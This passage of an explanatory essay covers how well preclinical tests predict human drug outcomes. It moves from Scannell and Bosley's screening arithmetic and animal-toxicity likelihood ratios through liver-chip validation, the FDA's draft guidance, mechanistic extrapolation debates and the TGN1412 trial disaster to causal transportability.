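*T* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

where *E* stands for everything about the compound's value that the test does not capture. *E* averages zero and is independent of *X*, so choosing the compound with the highest score neither raises nor lowers the expected *E*. The expected true value of the chosen compound is therefore *r* times the expected highest score, which is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

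| Compounds tested | Expected highest score | True value if *r* = 0.4 | True value if *r* = 0.5 | True value if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

The highest-scoring of 10,000 compounds has an expected value of 1.93 when *r* is 0.5, about the same as the highest-scoring of only 1,000 when *r* is 0.6 (1.94). Testing ten times as many compounds raises the expected value by only 19% here, because the highest score rises slowly as the number of compounds grows. Improving *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 20%. The advantage of the better test grows with the size of the search. With an *r* of 0.5, a company would have to test about 450 compounds to match the best of 100 at an *r* of 0.6, and about 300,000 to match the best of 10,000.

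Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a selected compound is good enough to work in people. In an example from the later paper, one compound in a thousand is good enough and the company selects the top one in 10,000. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%, about as much as testing 40 times as many compounds would. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.7 across all the work before human trials could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters phase 1. They base that estimate on a financial model of a typical large company, not on real companies' accounts.

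The calculation assumes that scores and outcomes are related in the same way among the highest scores as among the rest. This may not be true in a real screen, because a compound that interferes with the chemistry of the test can get a top score without affecting the disease. The more compounds a company tests, the more of these it will find. Scannell and Bosley tried other statistical distributions and often got similar results, but not always. They limit their conclusion to searches where good candidates are rare, which describes early drug discovery better than late clinical trials.

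A company can also combine tests. If two tests each have a correlation of *r* with the human outcome and a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of their standardised scores has a correlation of *r* × √(2/(1 + ρ)) with the outcome. If *r* is 0.5, the average reaches only 0.51 when the tests nearly duplicate each other (ρ = 0.9), but 0.63 when they are less alike (ρ = 0.25). Scannell and colleagues apply this to critics' complaint that different sets of cancer cell lines give different results. If the critics are right, pooling the results would be more useful than if the sets agreed.

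Under the principle of convergent validity, agreement between two tests is evidence that they measure the same thing, but a second test improves a prediction only if it adds information about the outcome. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first test and poorly with results in patients.

### The decline in drug research

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold decline overall. Meanwhile, the research tools improved greatly. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

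Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average predictive validity of the tests in use fell, which cancelled the gains in speed. In the table above, a fall in *r* from 0.5 to 0.4 would cancel an increase from 1,000 compounds to more than 20,000. They propose two reasons for the fall. First, good tests were needed less once they had led to good drugs, while poor tests stayed in use because the diseases they targeted remained uncured. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective drugs, which later became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Second, companies switched to tests that were fast and cheap but further removed from patients.

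Scannell and colleagues illustrate the second reason with antibacterial drugs. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and in bacterial cultures. One dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish but protected the mice, because the body converts it into its active form. His work led to Prontosil, the first useful sulphanilamide drug. By 1995, the industry had switched to testing huge collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens with up to 500,000 compounds each and found five promising leads, but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people.

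Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds, chosen with an *r* of 0.8, is more likely to work in people than the best of 10 million chosen with an *r* of 0.2. The formula above gives expected values of about 2.2 and 1.1. Both values of *r* are illustrative, because nobody measured the predictive validity of either method. Other explanations they consider are that modern collections contained few compounds suited to killing bacteria, and that a drug that works against many species is harder to find than one for streptococcal infections. They reply that Domagk also had a limited range of chemistry to choose from, and that the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s with tests much like his.

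That reply leaves open whether the earlier searches had already found the easiest drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that such "low hanging fruit" explanations are often circular, because people judge how easy the remaining drugs are to find by how much research it takes to find them. Their own explanation could be circular too if people judge a test's predictive validity by whether it found a drug. The theory shows that a modest fall in *r* could have caused a large fall in productivity. To show that it did, researchers would need independent estimates of *r* from different decades.

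### Why the correlation is hard to measure

A company cannot calculate *r* for all its candidates because it never tests the rejected ones in people. The candidates it does test all scored highly, so their scores are similar, which makes the correlation harder to detect.

Suppose the true *r* is 0.5 and only the top 1% of compounds go into human trials. Within that group, the scores have a variance of about 0.10, compared with 1 among all compounds, so the expected correlation between scores and human outcomes falls to about 0.18. With 30 such drugs, the standard error would be about 0.19, so the company could not tell its fairly good test from a useless one.

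Small differences in *r* are valuable but very hard to detect. If each test were assessed on a separate set of candidates, researchers would need human results for about 760 candidates per test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an *r* of 0.5 from one of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level. Few areas of medicine have tested that many drugs in people.

Scannell and colleagues recommend running a test on drugs whose effects in people are already known or, if there are too few of these, asking experts to estimate *r* with a range of uncertainty. A test that detects only drugs with familiar mechanisms, as the forced swim test may do, can score too well on known drugs, and the experts may share the assumptions that made the test popular. The experts' estimates can still influence a decision that the company would otherwise make without considering predictive validity. Scannell and colleagues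 cite a review of the briefing documents for 28 drugs entering phase 1, in which fewer than a third gave any justification for the choice of animal model.

A test's correlation with human outcomes, *r*, depends on what the test is used to predict. For decades, cancer researchers screened drugs on cell lines that grow fast in the laboratory. The drugs they found cured some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most advanced cancers. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. A correlation measured on leukaemia drugs would have overstated how well the cell lines predicted results in colon cancer.

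### From a toxic result to a risk

Safety decisions often depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug will damage the liver. Sensitivity is the share of drugs toxic to people that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it clears. For a single new drug, likelihood ratios show how much the test result should change the estimated risk.

- The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It compares how often toxic and harmless drugs are flagged.
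- The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. It compares how often toxic and harmless drugs are cleared.

The odds of toxicity after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio for the test's result. A ratio of 1 leaves the risk unchanged.

Monticello and colleagues (2017) compared animal and human results for 182 drugs for an industry consortium. According to Filipova and colleagues, the animal tests had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. People also showed toxicity in 43% of the cases where animals did (the positive predictive value), and showed none in 86% of the cases where animals showed none (the negative predictive value).

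These four figures are consistent only if about 20% of the cases compared were toxic in people, which is odds of 0.25. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.48/0.16 = 3.0, so a toxic animal result raises the odds to 0.75, a risk of 43%. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.52/0.84 = 0.62, so a non-toxic result lowers the odds to 0.155, a risk of about 13%.

Anyone who called every drug harmless without testing it would have been right 80% of the time, and clean animal results raised that to about 86%. The 86% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, take it to mean that clean animal results strongly predict clean human ones.

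Animal tests had a sensitivity of only 48% in Monticello and colleagues' data, but they flagged toxic drugs three times as often as harmless ones. A coin toss would flag half of each, so its likelihood ratios would both be 1. Critics can underrate animal tests by looking only at the sensitivity. *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* compares the predictive value of animal studies for some organ systems to the spin of a coin.

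### The 71% that is not an accuracy rate

The best-known figure on animal toxicity tests comes from a survey by Olson and colleagues (2000), described in *Animal to human translation*. Twelve drug companies reported 221 toxic effects that 150 compounds had caused in people. In 71% of cases, at least one animal species had shown a matching effect. Non-rodents showed it in 63% of cases and rodents in 43%, so both groups showed it in 35% (63 + 43 − 71) and rodents alone in only 8%.

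The 71% is a sensitivity. Olson and colleagues included only compounds that had proved toxic to people, so their data cannot show how often animals react to drugs that people tolerate, which is needed to calculate a specificity or a likelihood ratio. A laboratory that declared every drug toxic without testing any would score 100% on the same sample, but its results would be useless for choosing between drugs.

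*The Nuremberg Code subverts human health and safety by requiring animal modeling* objects that studies like this one count a match in any species as a success for animals in general. Pooling results across species is reasonable if companies test several species and act on a warning from any of them, but they then have to accept the false alarms from every species too. If two species each flag 20% of harmless drugs, independently of each other, 36% of harmless drugs will trigger a warning in at least one species.

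Other samples give very different sensitivities. *Animal to human translation* reports that animal data could have predicted 48% of 1,256 adverse reactions to drugs approved in Japan. Filipova and colleagues cite a study in which animals had shown only 19% of serious reactions discovered after drugs went on sale. That sample is biased towards failure, because reactions discovered that late are mostly those that earlier tests and trials missed.

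The human data used to judge a test can also be wrong. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* compared animal results with phase 1 trials of 108 cancer drugs and found that the animals did not accurately predict the side effects. It also notes that phase 1 trials are small. If a drug harms one patient in a hundred, a trial of 30 patients has only a 26% chance of including anyone the drug harms. An animal test that correctly predicted the harm would therefore usually count as a false alarm.

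### How much a clean animal result adds

Critics of animal testing argue that a toxic result in animals may be informative but that a non-toxic one adds little. *Animal to human translation* summarises a study in which a toxic result in dogs greatly raised the probability of toxicity in people, while a non-toxic result barely lowered it.

Liu and Fan, who work for Johnson & Johnson, found much the same in the largest comparison so far. They combined two commercial databases covering 7,565 drugs and checked whether each side effect appeared in animals, in people, in both or in neither. For most side effects, not finding the effect in animals reduced the odds of finding it in people by a factor of less than three. When they grouped side effects by organ system, the factor was usually close to one.

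How much a positive result raised the odds of a side effect depended on how precisely the databases described the side effect. The positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies those odds, was 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity" and 3.2 for "liver disorder", but 322 for immune-mediated hepatitis, in which the immune system attacks the liver. If the risk was 1% beforehand, a positive result raises it to about 2% when the ratio is 2.2 and about 76% when it is 322. Liu and Fan explain that broad terms combine injuries with different causes.

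The very high ratios should be treated with caution. In dogs, gastrointestinal perforation had an infinite ratio because the databases contained no case in which a drug perforated a dog's gut but not a person's. Researchers also create animal models to reproduce side effects that doctors have already seen in patients. If a database includes such experiments, part of the match between animals and people exists because researchers designed the models to produce it, and that part does not show that animal tests would have predicted those side effects.

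Missing data may also partly explain the low value of clean results. Liu and Fan had to count a side effect as absent if neither database recorded it, although some laboratories may never have looked for it. Suppose animals show 60% of the toxic effects that occur in people and give false alarms for 10% of the rest, but the databases contain only half of these animal findings. The measured rates are then 30% and 5%. The positive likelihood ratio is still 6, but the negative ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.74, so a clean result looks much less reassuring than it should.

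Companies also abandon some drugs because of toxicity in animals, which has a similar effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drugs would be toxic to people, and animal tests have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The tests flag 140 toxic and 160 harmless drugs. If companies drop half of each flagged group before human trials, researchers who study the remaining drugs will calculate a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 89%. They will also calculate a negative likelihood ratio of 0.52, when the true ratio is 0.375.

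Differences in dose also complicate the comparison. Toxicologists often give animals much more of a drug than patients will receive, and use the results to choose a safe starting dose for people. If people then take a low dose and stay well, the animal result counts as a false alarm, even though acting on it may have prevented the harm. Liu and Fan therefore also analysed cases in which drug levels in the blood of animals and people differed by less than a factor of ten. Only 94 side effects showed a statistically significant match, compared with 850 in the full data, partly because far fewer drugs had the necessary measurements.

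A negative test result can be at least as useful as a positive one. *Animal to human translation* describes a comparison of 287 drugs tested in rodents for whether they cause cancer, of which 161 tested positive. The percentages it reports imply that roughly 32 drugs were positive in both rodents and people, 129 in rodents only, 12 in people only and 114 in neither.

| | Monticello and colleagues | Cancer tests in rodents |
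|---|---|---|
| Positive likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Risk before the animal test | 20% | 15% |
| Risk after a positive result | 43% | 20% |
| Risk after a clean result | 13% | 10% |

In the cancer comparison, a positive result barely raises the estimated risk because so many harmless drugs cause tumours in rodents. A clean result lowers the estimated risk by more than a third, as it does in Monticello and colleagues' data. Saying that a clean animal result "adds little" is therefore too strong for these two comparisons, although critics are right that it is far from a guarantee.

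Monticello and colleagues argue the industry's case that animal tests make it possible to start human trials safely. For that purpose, the tests need to help researchers choose a low first dose and identify which organs doctors should monitor. They can do this even if they miss half of the side effects that appear later. The same evidence does not support telling patients that a drug is safe because animals tolerated it.

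### Fialuridine and liver chips

In 1993, fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, caused fatal liver failure in a clinical trial after passing its animal tests. The case shows that a drug can appear safe in animals and still kill people, but it doesn't show how often this happens, since people remember the case because the tests failed. The same kind of selection is why we can't calculate a specificity from Olson and colleagues' survey.

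Larger samples suggest that animal tests often miss liver damage that drugs cause in people. *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* cites an analysis of drugs with evidence of liver toxicity in people. Rodents showed similar toxicity for only 60% of more than 800 compounds from the medical literature and 49% of more than 130 from European regulatory reports.

A liver chip is a small device in which human liver cells grow while fluid flows past them. The chip might detect damage that depends on how human cells process a drug, but it might miss damage that depends on the rest of the body, such as an immune reaction that begins outside the liver.

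Scannell and colleagues describe standards that an industry consortium has developed for liver chips. A chip should make set amounts of albumin and urea, which healthy livers produce, and should distinguish a list of drugs known to damage the liver from less toxic drugs in the same classes. Using similar drugs makes the test harder, because a chip that can distinguish a poison from sugar may still fail to distinguish two similar antibiotics. But the standards give little guidance on dose. Almost any drug will kill cells at a high enough dose, so researchers who choose the dose after seeing the results could make a chip look better than it is. Experts also define "known toxicity" in different ways.

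A perfect measured specificity is weaker evidence when a study includes fewer harmless drugs. If a chip correctly classifies all five harmless drugs in a study, its measured specificity is 100%. But a chip with a true specificity of 55% would classify all five correctly in about 5% of such studies, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The 95% lower confidence limit is therefore about 55%.

| Harmless drugs tested, all cleared | 95% lower limit for specificity | Positive likelihood ratio at that limit, if sensitivity is 80% |
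|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 74% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 86% | 5.8 |
| 59 | 95% | 16 |

Because the chip gave no false alarms, its estimated positive likelihood ratio is infinite, as it was for perforated guts in dogs. But the test included only five harmless drugs, so the data are also compatible with a ratio of 1.8, below the 3.0 for the animals in Monticello and colleagues' comparison. Testing additional toxic drugs would give a better estimate of sensitivity but would not reduce this uncertainty. Using several chips for each drug would not reduce it much either, because the uncertainty is about how the chip responds to other harmless drugs.

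The maker of a chip has a commercial interest in showing that it works. It can make its own tests more credible by fixing the doses and the toxicity threshold in advance, and by keeping its staff from knowing which drug each chip receives. An independent laboratory should then repeat the test with drugs that the maker did not choose.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's March 2026 draft guidance sets out four features of validation for liver chips and other new approach methodologies (NAMs) that drug companies use to test safety.

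| Feature | What the company should show | Example for a liver chip |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Which question and decision the result will inform | Deciding how closely to monitor patients' livers in a trial |
| Human biological relevance | How the method reflects the human biology involved in the toxicity | It contains the relevant liver cells and can metabolise drugs |
| Technical characterisation | That the method gives reliable and reproducible results, and how well it predicts | New batches of cells give the same results, and the chip's material does not absorb the drug |
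| Fitness for purpose | That the result helps the agency decide | It identifies risk at least as well as an established method, where one exists |

Predictive validity comes under technical characterisation, where the FDA asks for measures such as sensitivity and specificity for the particular context of use. The other requirements partly explain why a method might predict human outcomes well or badly. For example, if the walls of a chip absorb a drug, the cells receive a lower dose than intended and a toxic drug may look harmless.

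The FDA weighs even unvalidated results alongside other evidence, so a test with modest likelihood ratios can still be useful. Suppose a drug has a 20% risk of toxicity, animals tolerate it (a negative likelihood ratio of 0.62), and an unvalidated chip also finds no damage. If the chip's negative ratio is 0.3, the risk falls to about 4%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same toxic drugs, the risk is higher than 4%. Without validation, the agency also can't be confident that the chip's ratio is 0.3, so it should give the result less weight.

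The guidance also distinguishes validation from qualification, in which the FDA decides that drug developers can rely on a tool for a stated use. A company can submit data from a method that has not been qualified, but the agency still wants evidence of how good the data are.

On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", to match a 2022 law under which both animal and non-animal methods can provide evidence for starting human trials. The rule does not ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company must provide. The agency also opened a database with 25 examples of new approach methodologies (NAMs) from its published reviews.

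Commenters on the draft guidance generally welcomed it but feared it could slow the use of new methods. The Physicians Committee (2026), which campaigns to replace animal experiments, warned that the emphasis on validation could lead companies and regulators to wait for a long formal process even when a method is already useful. The American Association for Cancer Research asked the FDA to make clear that the features are guiding principles, not a checklist. It also argued that fitness for purpose should be a conclusion drawn from the other three features rather than a separate requirement.

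Both organisations object to treating animal tests as the standard of comparison. By Monticello and colleagues' figures, a chip that always predicted correctly whether a drug is toxic to people would disagree with the animal tests in about 23% of cases and would clear 57% of the drugs they flagged. A reviewer who took the animal results as the truth would conclude that this perfect chip misses more than half of all toxic drugs. Under the draft guidance, a new method is judged by whether it identifies risk at least as well as the old one, so it does not have to agree with animal results. But that comparison is fair only if both methods are checked against results in people.

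The AACR also wants the FDA to ask for measures of predictive performance only "if possible". This would help methods for rare kinds of toxicity, where too few drugs have known effects in people to calculate sensitivity or specificity. If the FDA applied the exception more widely, companies could avoid measuring predictive performance even where enough such drugs exist.

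## Arguing from mechanism when there is no track record

To measure how well a test predicts human outcomes, researchers need a set of drugs with known effects in people. When a drug works in a new way, there are no earlier drugs like it to compare, so researchers must argue from mechanism, the chain of steps through which a cause produces its effect. If a drug protects rats by blocking an enzyme, and the enzyme has the same function in people, the drug should protect people too.

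The philosopher Daniel Steel identified a problem with this reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats resemble people in the relevant respects, researchers need to know how the mechanism works in people. But if they know that, they can already predict what the drug will do in people and don't need the rats. *What's successful extrapolation* (Khosrowi, 2021) builds on this problem to work out what any successful method of extrapolation must avoid.

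### Whether evolution blocks the inference

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), argued that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot justify causal conclusions about them. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can infer an effect in people from an effect in animals only if both species share the features that produce it and do not differ in any other way that would alter it.
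2. Species evolved separately and under different pressures, so organs with the same function may work through different mechanisms.
3. The parts of an organism depend on one another, so a difference in one part tends to cause differences elsewhere.
4. Researchers should therefore expect differences that alter the effect, and cannot assume that there are none.
5. An effect in animals therefore does not justify the conclusion that people will show the same effect.

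LaFollette and Shanks's demand that there be no relevant differences is the weak point, because people also differ from one another. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began prescribing it. By that standard, hardly any trial could support a conclusion about patients outside it. The evolutionary premises also leave out the many mechanisms that related species inherit from a common ancestor. In Monticello and colleagues' comparison, a toxic result in animals tripled the odds of toxicity in people, so animal results can be informative even when nobody has ruled out every difference.

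Steel accepts that there are relevant differences between a model and its target, and tries to find the ones that matter. According to *Models and mechanisms*, researchers must then explain how they can extrapolate despite relevant differences, and how they can tell that a model is suitable when they have only limited information about the target. The proposed solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare animals and people only at the stages where they are likely to differ significantly.

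Researchers can often limit the comparison to stages close to the final outcome, because an earlier difference matters only if it causes a later one. Suppose rats absorb a drug from the gut more slowly than people do. If the drug still reaches the same concentration at its target for the same length of time, and acts only through that target, researchers can ignore the difference in absorption. Steel uses the term "bottleneck" for a stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass.

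Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds, which causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Mice, rats and people all convert it into the same reactive product, and mice do so fastest. But mice then neutralise the product much more effectively than rats or people do. In rats, the product binds to DNA in the liver and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to people. Someone who compared only the conversion would have found all three species similar, and might have picked the mouse because it converts the poison fastest.

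### Howick, Glasziou and Aronson's objections

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel has not escaped the circle. Scientists knew that rats and people process aflatoxin similarly only because they had studied people or human samples. Howick and colleagues argue that once those human studies exist, the rat study is redundant.

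This objection goes too far, because the human studies in the example measured how the body processes aflatoxin, not whether it causes cancer. The rat studies linked the damaged DNA to tumours. Together, the two kinds of evidence support a conclusion that neither supports alone, as long as the steps from damaged DNA to cancer are similar in rats and people. Researchers still have to assume that similarity or find other evidence for it, so Steel's method reduces the uncertainty in extrapolating from rats to people but does not remove it.

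Howick and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. Researchers often don't know the whole mechanism, so a drug may act through an unknown route that bypasses the supposed bottleneck. Another objection is that findings about mechanisms come from tightly controlled laboratory experiments, whose results may not extrapolate. In the laboratory, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down many steroids. But in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of androgenic steroids, presumably because the body compensated. Finally, the same mechanism may behave differently on different occasions. Epilepsy drugs, for example, can cause seizures as well as prevent them.

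They accept some mechanistic arguments. Benoxaprofen is broken down in the liver, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors had reason to expect problems before any elderly patient took it. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose artery burst, and a brain scan can show which kind of stroke a patient had. In both cases, researchers had strong independent evidence for the part of the mechanism that mattered.

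### TGN1412 and the monkeys

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system's B cells. It binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, another kind of immune cell. A T cell normally multiplies only after it receives one signal through its T-cell receptor and another through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, so immunologists called it a superagonist. In animal studies, antibodies of this kind mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

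*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes how the company chose animals for testing the antibody. Rodents were unsuitable because the antibody binds only weakly to their CD28. Cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys seemed much better, because the outer part of their CD28 was thought to be identical to the human version and bound the antibody about equally well. Their Fc receptors, which bind the stem of an antibody, also resembled human ones.

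The monkeys received up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight weekly for four weeks without becoming ill. Their T cells multiplied as expected, and levels of some cytokines, the signalling proteins that immune cells release, rose moderately. The company took 50 mg/kg as the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose that had caused no apparent harm, and chose a dose 500 times smaller, 0.1 mg/kg, for the first human trial.

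*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial held on 13 March 2006 at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 and two received salt water. Staff gave the infusions 10 minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the antibody had a severe inflammatory reaction. They developed back pain, nausea or diarrhoea, and later fever and low blood pressure.

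Eight hours after the infusions, the men's median count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had fallen by 97%. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail, and doctors moved them to intensive care 12 to 16 hours after the infusions. All six needed dialysis and survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Doctors call this kind of reaction a cytokine storm because the immune system releases huge amounts of inflammatory cytokines.

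The schedule made the accident worse. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, so most of the men had received the antibody before the first could show symptoms. All six had back pain within 95 minutes. Waiting two hours after dosing the first volunteer would probably have limited the harm to one man, if he had received the antibody rather than salt water.

### The comparison that would have revealed the danger

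Some scientists suspected that monkey and human CD28 were not identical after all. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* settled this by sequencing the receptor from 14 rhesus and 11 cynomolgus monkeys. The outer part matched the human version in every animal, and the antibody TGN1412 bound similarly to the T cells of both species. The part that crosses the cell membrane had three differences. The monkeys' T cells also lacked the calcium response to TGN1412, an early sign of activation.

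*Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) reports a more important difference in effector memory T cells, which are left over from earlier infections and can respond quickly if the same infection returns. In people, the CD4+ type of these cells carries CD28 and releases inflammatory cytokines when TGN1412 stimulates it. In the monkeys, the same cells lack CD28, so the antibody cannot activate them.

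| Stage | People | Monkeys | Compared before the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer part of CD28 | Same sequence | Same sequence | Yes |
| Binding of the antibody | Strong | Strong | Yes |
| T cells multiply | Yes, in laboratory cultures | Yes | Yes |
| CD28 on CD4+ effector memory T cells | Present | Absent | No |
| Release of inflammatory cytokines | Massive | Moderate | Not adequately |

The first three comparisons were correct but covered stages too early in the causal chain. The antibody binds to identical receptors in both species, which shows that it can reach the same target but not which cells carry that target or what those cells do next. Following Steel's advice to compare stages close to the outcome would have meant comparing cytokine release. The crucial experiment was to expose human and monkey immune cells to the antibody and measure the cytokines they released.

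Researchers could have done this without knowing about the memory cells, because a blood sample contains many kinds of immune cell. But Howick and colleagues' warning about laboratory conditions also applies here. Attarwala reports that TGN1412 had passed tests on human white blood cells before the trial. In later experiments, researchers obtained a strong cytokine response by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it dissolved. *Living in LALA land* adds that the cells activated only if the antibody's stem also engaged other molecules, a requirement scientists seem to have underestimated. The comparison could therefore have missed the danger if researchers had presented the antibody to the cells in the wrong way.

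There was another warning sign before the trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) points out that the expected preference for regulatory T cells came from experiments in rodents, although most T cells carry CD28. It suggests that failing to investigate this surprising preference may have been the root cause of the disaster. An immunologist writing on TeGenero's notepaper had told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but not zero.

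Rodents were also misleading because, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they do not develop effector memory T cells. Mice carrying human immune cells did release human cytokines after receiving TGN1412, but researchers tested them only after the disaster.

The TGN1412 case supports LaFollette and Shanks's claim that a hidden difference between species can reverse a prediction, but like the fialuridine case, it does not show how often this happens. The circle still applies to detecting the cytokine storm, because a good test on human cells would have made the monkeys unnecessary for that purpose, as Howick and colleagues' argument implies. The monkeys could still provide information that cells in a dish cannot, such as how long the antibody stays in the blood.

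### Choosing the first dose

A 500-fold margin protects volunteers if people are somewhat more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but not if the monkeys lack the cells that cause it, because those monkeys would look healthy at almost any dose. The margin can also be much smaller than it sounds if the drug already occupies most of its receptors at the lower dose.

The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg, spread through about 40 ml of blood plasma per kilogram, gives a concentration of 2.5 mg per litre, or about 17 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) for an antibody of typical size. Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is 2 nmol/L.

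| Dose | Concentration | Receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg/kg (monkeys) | 8,300 nmol/L | 99.98% |
| 0.1 mg/kg (volunteers) | 17 nmol/L | 89% |
| 0.0013 mg/kg | 0.22 nmol/L | 10% |

Cutting the dose 500-fold lowers receptor occupancy by only 11 percentage points, but a further 75-fold cut lowers it to 10%. The calculation ignores the antibody's spread into tissues and the number of receptors, but it agrees with later laboratory evidence that the volunteers received close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most.

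After the accident, the British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff. It recommended that developers base first doses on the "minimal anticipated biological effect level" (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). Developers estimate the MABEL from receptor occupancy, tests on human cells and animal data. The NOAEL method instead starts from the highest dose that seemed harmless in animals.

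European guidance has since adopted this approach for drugs whose effects in people are especially uncertain. For many conventional drugs, developers still convert the NOAEL from animals into an equivalent human dose and divide it by a safety factor. The accuracy of the MABEL depends on the tests used to set it. If researchers had relied only on the tests with dissolved TGN1412, they could have set it much too high. Even 10% receptor occupancy may be unsafe, because a strong activator may need only a few receptors to have an effect.

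Careful trial design can limit the harm when the mechanistic argument is wrong. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the Royal Statistical Society advised giving a high-risk drug to one person first and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. The Society also recommended excluding healthy volunteers from the riskiest first trials and, if there is even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm, holding the trial in a hospital with full intensive care.

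### Recalculating an effect for another population

Steel's method does not specify how to calculate an effect once researchers have found a difference. From 2011, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical treatment of this problem, which they call transportability. Researchers first draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then mark every variable that may behave differently in the two populations. If they leave a variable unmarked, they are claiming that the process that determines it is the same in both.

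The mathematics then determines whether researchers can calculate the effect in the target from the experiment and whatever they can observe in the target. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common certain groups are, such as age groups, and the treatment has the same effect within each group. The formula is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The asterisk marks the target population. The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in the target if everyone receives treatment *x*, and "do" means that researchers assign the treatment rather than just observe who takes it. On the right, *z* is the group a person belongs to. Researchers take the probability of the outcome in each group from the experiment, multiply it by that group's share of the target population, and add up the results.

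Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in younger patients and 5 points in older ones.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Average gain in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the trial | 20 points | 5 points | |
| Share of the trial | 80% | 20% | 17 points |
| Share of the target | 30% | 70% | 9.5 points |

The average effect in the target population is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points, a little over half the trial's result. Researchers didn't have to give the drug to the target population to calculate this. They needed only its age distribution, which is much easier to obtain than the drug's effect. They therefore avoid the circle, as long as the effect within each age group is the same in the trial and the target.

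Now suppose that older patients in the target take another medicine that interacts with the drug, so that the drug lowers their recovery rate by 5 points. The true average effect is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points. No reweighting of the trial's two age groups can produce this result, because an average of 20 and 5 must lie between them. Researchers could treat patients on the other medicine as a further group, but only if some of the trial's patients took it. Reweighting the monkeys in the TGN1412 studies would have failed for the same reason, because none of them had CD28 on their CD4+ effector memory cells.

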